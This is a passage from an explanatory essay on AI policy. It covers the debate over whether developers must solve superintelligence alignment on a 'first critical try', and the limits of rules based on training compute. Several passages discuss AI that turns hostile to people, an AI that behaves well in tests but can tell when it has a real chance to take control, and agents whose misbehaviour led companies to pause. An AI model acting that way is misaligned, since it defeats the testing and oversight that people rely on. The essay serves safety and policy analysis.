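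MIRI's essay says that many of the problems with superintelligence won't appear in weaker, safe systems, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar claim, which critics questioned. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their views. It quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who complains that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He thinks people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. It also quotes Paul Christiano, who agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try but says they can still learn something useful from earlier failures.

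Yudkowsky answered Shlegeris with a story about a city that raises a dragon. However much the citizens learn from the harmless baby, they eventually face an adult that can burn the city down, and what they learned has to work the first time. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

He gave a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between AI that can't overpower people and AI that can. Developers notice early signs of 12 and find another six by deliberately looking, but miss the last six. If those six defeat a third of the developers' solutions, everyone dies. Another commenter objected that two-thirds of the solutions may be plenty if they back each other up and have different weaknesses.

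*generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an imaginary dialogue about this argument, raises a different problem. If 24 independent things must all go right and each has a 95% chance, the chance that they all do is only 29%. For a 90% chance overall, each would need about 99.6%. But the 24 things may not be independent. Image generators exist, even though the same reasoning would imply that no program could learn to draw, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right separately.

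A reader of the dialogue suggested looking at developers' records. If a team keeps discovering problems only after they occur, we should expect it to miss the next one too, while a team that prevents them deserves more confidence. By this test, it is a bad sign that the companies paused in 2026 after their own agents misbehaved, although the pauses also show that an early failure can prompt a response.

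Shlegeris himself replied that two situations can differ without the step between them being especially risky. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thought the danger depends on how capable AI is when it becomes hostile to people and how capable it must be to defeat them. If AI becomes hostile while it is still much weaker than people, researchers can study the hostility and test remedies. If it becomes hostile only long after it has surpassed people, researchers will first have very capable AI that is willing to help.

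The speed of progress matters in the hardest case, when AI reaches both levels at about the same time. If the second level takes ten times as much effective compute as the first, researchers would have about six months to 3.6 years between the two at the growth rates considered earlier.

More time wouldn't remove every difficulty. One participant contrasted AI with cars, where a crash test is informative because the tested car is almost identical to those on the road. An AI may be able to tell whether it has a real opportunity to take control. If so, even ten years of good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave when the opportunity came.

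The two sides could therefore agree on a three-year period, how many experiments people could run and how much work AI could do in that time, and still disagree about the risk. They would still have to settle whether the human-level systems could be trusted with the work. The MIRI staff member thought Greenblatt's example simply assumed that they could. The two sides would also disagree about whether remedies that worked on those systems would work on stronger ones. Another participant found 10 to 50 years of gradual progress plausible, but thought it more than 60% likely that by the end, AI systems that still didn't reliably share human goals would be running everything.

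Yudkowsky doubted that Anthropic could solve the problem even with two extra years. But he accepted that if a couple of years were enough, the world might be able to get them through less drastic measures than a global shutdown. So someone who thinks the problem is solvable but that companies won't take the time may want governments to slow AI down for a limited period.

### When rules based on training compute stop working

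To slow AI down, governments would first have to know what companies are training. The largest runs are relatively easy to find, because they need tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. This is one reason to base rules on training compute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a much stricter rule, an international ban on training runs above a set size. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that such a ban works only while training advanced AI requires large clusters of chips that governments are watching, and while any model someone could train below the limit is harmless.

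The ban applies to training because a finished model is much harder to contain. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. The parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte, and an ordinary training run leaves many copies on different machines, so a company can't prove that it has deleted them all.

Better software weakens the ban by reducing the compute needed for dangerous AI. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table shows how long it would be before a much smaller cluster could train a model that now needs 100,000 chips, in the same time. It also includes the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured in small runs and Anson Ho's guess of 10×. It ignores improvements in chips.

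| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 8 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 10.2 years | 20.9 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough. If software improvements help small clusters less than large ones, reaching that point would take longer than the table suggests.

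Developers could also get around the limit by spreading one training run across many small clusters, or by letting a model reason for longer after training. Barnett notes that very long reasoning may need a large cluster, which governments might already be watching. Training compute is already an imperfect guide to capability, since ranking models by it would probably have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

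AI that can do AI research is a particular problem for the ban, because its owner could use it to find better algorithms without another large training run. Limits on training could therefore stop working during the period when Greenblatt hopes AI will do safety research.

Many algorithmic innovations could have been developed under tight limits on compute. Such limits might still slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the experiments in the original papers used. About half the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer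 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight older chips. Nine innovations needed almost no computation, in some cases because they were more efficient ways to do the same calculation.

These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests in larger models and anything companies kept secret, so the research used more compute than they include. But researchers under a cap would probably have used their compute more carefully. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold per year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at about that level might slow progress.

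This count could also understate the effect of a cap, because a method can be discovered without its full benefit being realized. A cap on experiments wouldn't have prevented the discovery of the Transformer, but a cap on training runs would have prevented most of its benefit, because that benefit seems to grow with the size of the run.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. That would be hard to enforce, since researchers could move abroad and states might refuse to open their secret programmes to inspectors. Barnett also warns that governments may realise only afterwards that restraint has become impossible, and that they can hardly undo algorithmic progress. If dangerous AI keeps requiring very large runs, governments can wait longer for better evidence before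 deciding whether to limit training.
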